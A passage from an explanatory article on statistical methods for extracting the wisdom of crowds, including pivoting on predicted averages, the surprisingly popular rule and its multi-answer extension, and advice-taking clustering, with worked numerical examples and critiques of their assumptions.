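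An average of numerical estimates also overcounts shared information. Suppose the truth is 100 and everyone has read a report that puts it at 90. Such reports have an error variance of 600. Each person also has private evidence that centres on 100, with a variance of 400. Each person's best estimate gives the report a weight of 400/1,000, or 0.4, and the private evidence 0.6, so the crowd's average is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 100 = 96.

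If ten members pooled their evidence properly, they would give the report a weight of 6 per cent, and an infinite crowd would give it none. In the average of members' answers, its weight is 40 per cent however many people join. Using the report cuts a member's expected squared error from 400 to 240, but raises that of a very large crowd's average from almost zero to 0.4² × 600 = 96. Pulling guesses towards an expected value similarly makes each member more accurate but the crowd's average less accurate.

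The same conflict arose on Estimize, a website that collects users' forecasts of company earnings. According to *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, users who viewed more public information put less weight on their own private information. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the consensus became less accurate. Experiments that restricted what randomly selected users could see confirmed that independent forecasts gave a better consensus, and in November 2015 Estimize began hiding other people's forecasts.

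If members have already seen the same information, the organiser can't undo that, but can ask questions to gauge how much of it they share. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) proposes asking each person for an estimate and a prediction of the average of everybody's estimates. The gap between the average estimate and the average prediction shows which way to adjust, a correction known as pivoting.

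In the example, each member knows that the others have read the report and will give it a weight of 0.4. They don't know the others' private evidence, but their best guess of it is their own estimate of the truth. A member with estimate x_i therefore predicts that the average answer will be 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × x_i. Three members with typical evidence would answer as follows.

| Private evidence | Estimate | Prediction of the average |
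|---|---|---|
| 80 | 84 | 86.4 |
| 100 | 96 | 93.6 |
| 120 | 108 | 100.8 |
| Average: 100 | 96 | 93.6 |

The average prediction is closer to the report than the average estimate is, because the report enters the predictions twice. To find the exact correction, write w for the weight on private evidence, r for the report, x̄ for the average estimate and z̄ for the average prediction. In a large crowd,

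x̄ = (1 − w)r + wθ

z̄ = (1 − w)r + w x̄

Subtracting the second line from the first gives x̄ − z̄ = w(θ − x̄), so

θ = x̄ + (x̄ − z̄)/w

With w = 0.6, this is 96 + 2.4/0.6 = 100. The organiser can find w from the table without reading the report, because the difference between any two members' predictions is w times the difference between their estimates (7.2 points for every 12). An organiser who doubts that ratio can add only the gap, x̄ − z̄, without dividing it by w. This gives 98.4 here and never overshoots under the model, because w is at most one.

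The formula relies on people predicting others' answers well. If everyone expects others to agree with them, the average prediction equals the average answer and the correction is zero. In the example, if the predictions are 1 point too low on average, the corrected estimate is about 1.7 points too high. The example also assumes that everyone sees the same report and uses the same weights. With several overlapping reports, each seen by some members, one ratio can't describe all the overlaps.

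### More than two possible answers

The surprisingly popular rule chooses the answer whose support most exceeds what people predicted. It can fail when a question has three or more answers, because several of them can get more support than predicted. In Chen and colleagues' counterexample, the first of three answers is correct. People give it an average probability of 43.1 per cent, and a typical member predicted 42.9. But the second answer gets 27.4 per cent against a prediction of 24.8, so the rule chooses it instead. In this example, the rule gives the wrong answer whichever member makes the prediction.

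Chen and colleagues solve this by working out what the crowd's average belief would be under each possible answer, and then checking which one matches the actual average. For Philadelphia, the yes voter gives "yes" a probability of 67 per cent and predicts that the crowd's average probability for it will be 59.5 per cent. The no voter gives it 17 per cent and predicts 52.4. If a is the average when "yes" is correct and c the average when "no" is correct, then

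59.5 = (2/3)a + (1/3)c

52.4 = (1/6)a + (5/6)c

The solution is a = 64.3 for "yes" and c = 50 for "no". The crowd's actual average is 50, which matches c, so the answer is "no". For Columbia, the same steps give 50 for "yes" and 25 for "no", so the actual average of 50 points to "yes". The organiser needs as many people with sufficiently different beliefs as there are possible answers.

When there are more people than possible answers, the organiser can fit a line through everyone's pairs of belief and prediction, as in the pivot example, which used estimates. Libgober shows in *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* that this regression can generally recover the whole pattern of evidence behind people's beliefs. The method requires everyone to have started with the same prior beliefs.

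Chen and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the correct answer in a large crowd if most members' evidence is independent once the answer is fixed. They say this assumption suits product reviews but not political questions on which everyone follows the same few unreliable news sources. The procedure may also need a large crowd. For the Philadelphia question, their guarantee of 95 per cent reliability requires almost 9,000 people. That figure covers the worst case, and about 30 people would be enough if the organiser already knew that the two possible averages were 64.3 and 50.

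In a small crowd, even perfect answers may not be enough to identify the truth. Chen and colleagues describe two models of what a pair of people might know. Each person's beliefs, and their beliefs about the other's beliefs, are the same in both models. But given these beliefs, an answer has a 50 per cent chance of being correct in one model and no chance in the other. Asking about deeper levels of belief, such as what each person thinks the other thinks they think, doesn't remove the problem at any fixed depth.

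People may also misjudge what others believe. The procedure still works if these mistakes are small on average compared with the difference between the possible averages, which is 14.3 points for Philadelphia. Suppose all the members believe the average would be 54 if "yes" were correct and 60 if "no" were correct. The actual average of 50 is then closer to 54, and the organiser wrongly chooses "yes".

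In 2026 Chen and colleagues added an experiment comparing three methods on one set of questions. They asked 199 people at the National University of Singapore about the prices of NFTs, digital tokens that record ownership of an artwork or similar item. For 10 of the 20 NFTs, each participant divided 100 per cent among four price ranges and predicted how others would divide theirs. The researchers used a short quiz about cryptocurrencies to reduce the effect of careless answers.

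Their procedure missed the correct range by 1.25 ranges on average, compared with 1.50 for picking the range people gave the highest average probability. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.048, one-sided). The surprisingly popular rule handles only two answers, so they merged the four ranges into "low" and "high". Their procedure was then right for 12 of the 20 items and the surprisingly popular rule for 10.

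The comparison makes these results look stronger than they are. Eleven of the 20 items were in the low group, so someone who always answered "low" would have beaten the surprisingly popular rule and nearly matched the new procedure. Always naming the second-lowest range would have missed by 0.85 ranges on average, less than any of the methods tested. The participants seem to have known little about these prices, and no way of combining their answers could make up for that. The surprisingly popular rule did better on the most expensive items, placing three of the four in the high group, whereas the new procedure placed none there.

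### Who moves towards advice

Zhang's *Leveraging Collective Advice-Taking Behavior to Infer Accuracy* uses how far people move towards advice to find the better-informed part of a crowd on a single question. The organiser looks for clusters in the first estimates. If there are several, the organiser shows everyone a number such as the group's mean and lets them revise. The cluster that moves least is probably the best informed, so the organiser uses its estimates instead of the whole crowd's.

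In Zhang's model, the better-informed and worse-informed members each have their own bias and their own noise, and everyone revises so as to minimise their expected squared error. If x is the error of someone's own estimate and m is the error of the group's mean, a person who puts weight W on the mean has a new error of x − W(x − m). Its expected square is smallest when

W = E[x(x − m)] / E[(x − m)²]

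where E stands for the average that the person expects. Suppose the truth is 100, and 30 members have estimates that centre on it. The other 70 have estimates that centre on 60. Everyone has noise of 10, and the group's mean is 72. If the 30 know how biased the others are, they put a weight of 11 per cent on the mean. The 70, who think nobody is biased, trust the mean completely. An organiser who averages only the cluster near 100 avoids an error of 28 points.

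Zhang proves that the worse-informed members move more if the better-informed ones believe the others' bias is sufficiently larger than their own. Without that belief, the test can pick the wrong cluster. Suppose five members have unbiased estimates with a standard deviation of 20, and five share a large bias but have a standard deviation of only 5. If everyone knows these noise levels but thinks nobody is biased, the unbiased members move all the way to the mean and the biased ones move only 55 per cent of the way, so the organiser would keep the biased estimates. The test can also pick the wrong cluster when badly informed members are stubborn or well-informed ones like to conform.

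The clusters also have to be distinguishable. Zhang divides the distance between their centres by a typical spread within them, and a clean split usually needs a ratio above 2. In the seven-and-three crowd, the centres are 20 points apart and the noise is 20, so the ratio is at most 1 and the organiser sees a single cluster. If the noise were 5, the clusters would be easy to tell apart, but the method would then choose either 90 or 110, both further from the truth than the simple average of 96. Picking a cluster helps when one group is roughly right, but it can do worse than averaging when the groups' errors partly cancel.

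### An error nobody suspects

All these methods require someone in the crowd to know something about the others' errors. The person who knows about Harrisburg expects to be outvoted, readers of a report know that others have read it, and Zhang's better-informed members know that the rest are biased. If the members of the seven-and-three crowd believe their own signals are unbiased and have no evidence in common, each expects the crowd's average to be about the same as their own estimate. Their estimates and their predictions of the average then both average 96, so pivoting changes nothing.

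Pivoting can produce a definite correction that is still wrong. In the example where everyone has read the report, the truth could instead be 110, with every piece of evidence, public and private, biased 10 points downward without its readers knowing. The report's figure is still 90 and the private evidence still centres on 100. People therefore give the same estimates and predictions as before, and the corrected answer is again 100. Their reactions to advice would also be the same, so no calculation based on their answers or reactions can distinguish a truth of 100 from a truth of 110.

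Chen and colleagues allow people to be wrong about what others believe, but assume that everyone interprets their own evidence correctly. An organiser who suspects this assumption is wrong needs information from outside the crowd, such as the outcomes of similar questions or a measurement made in a different way.
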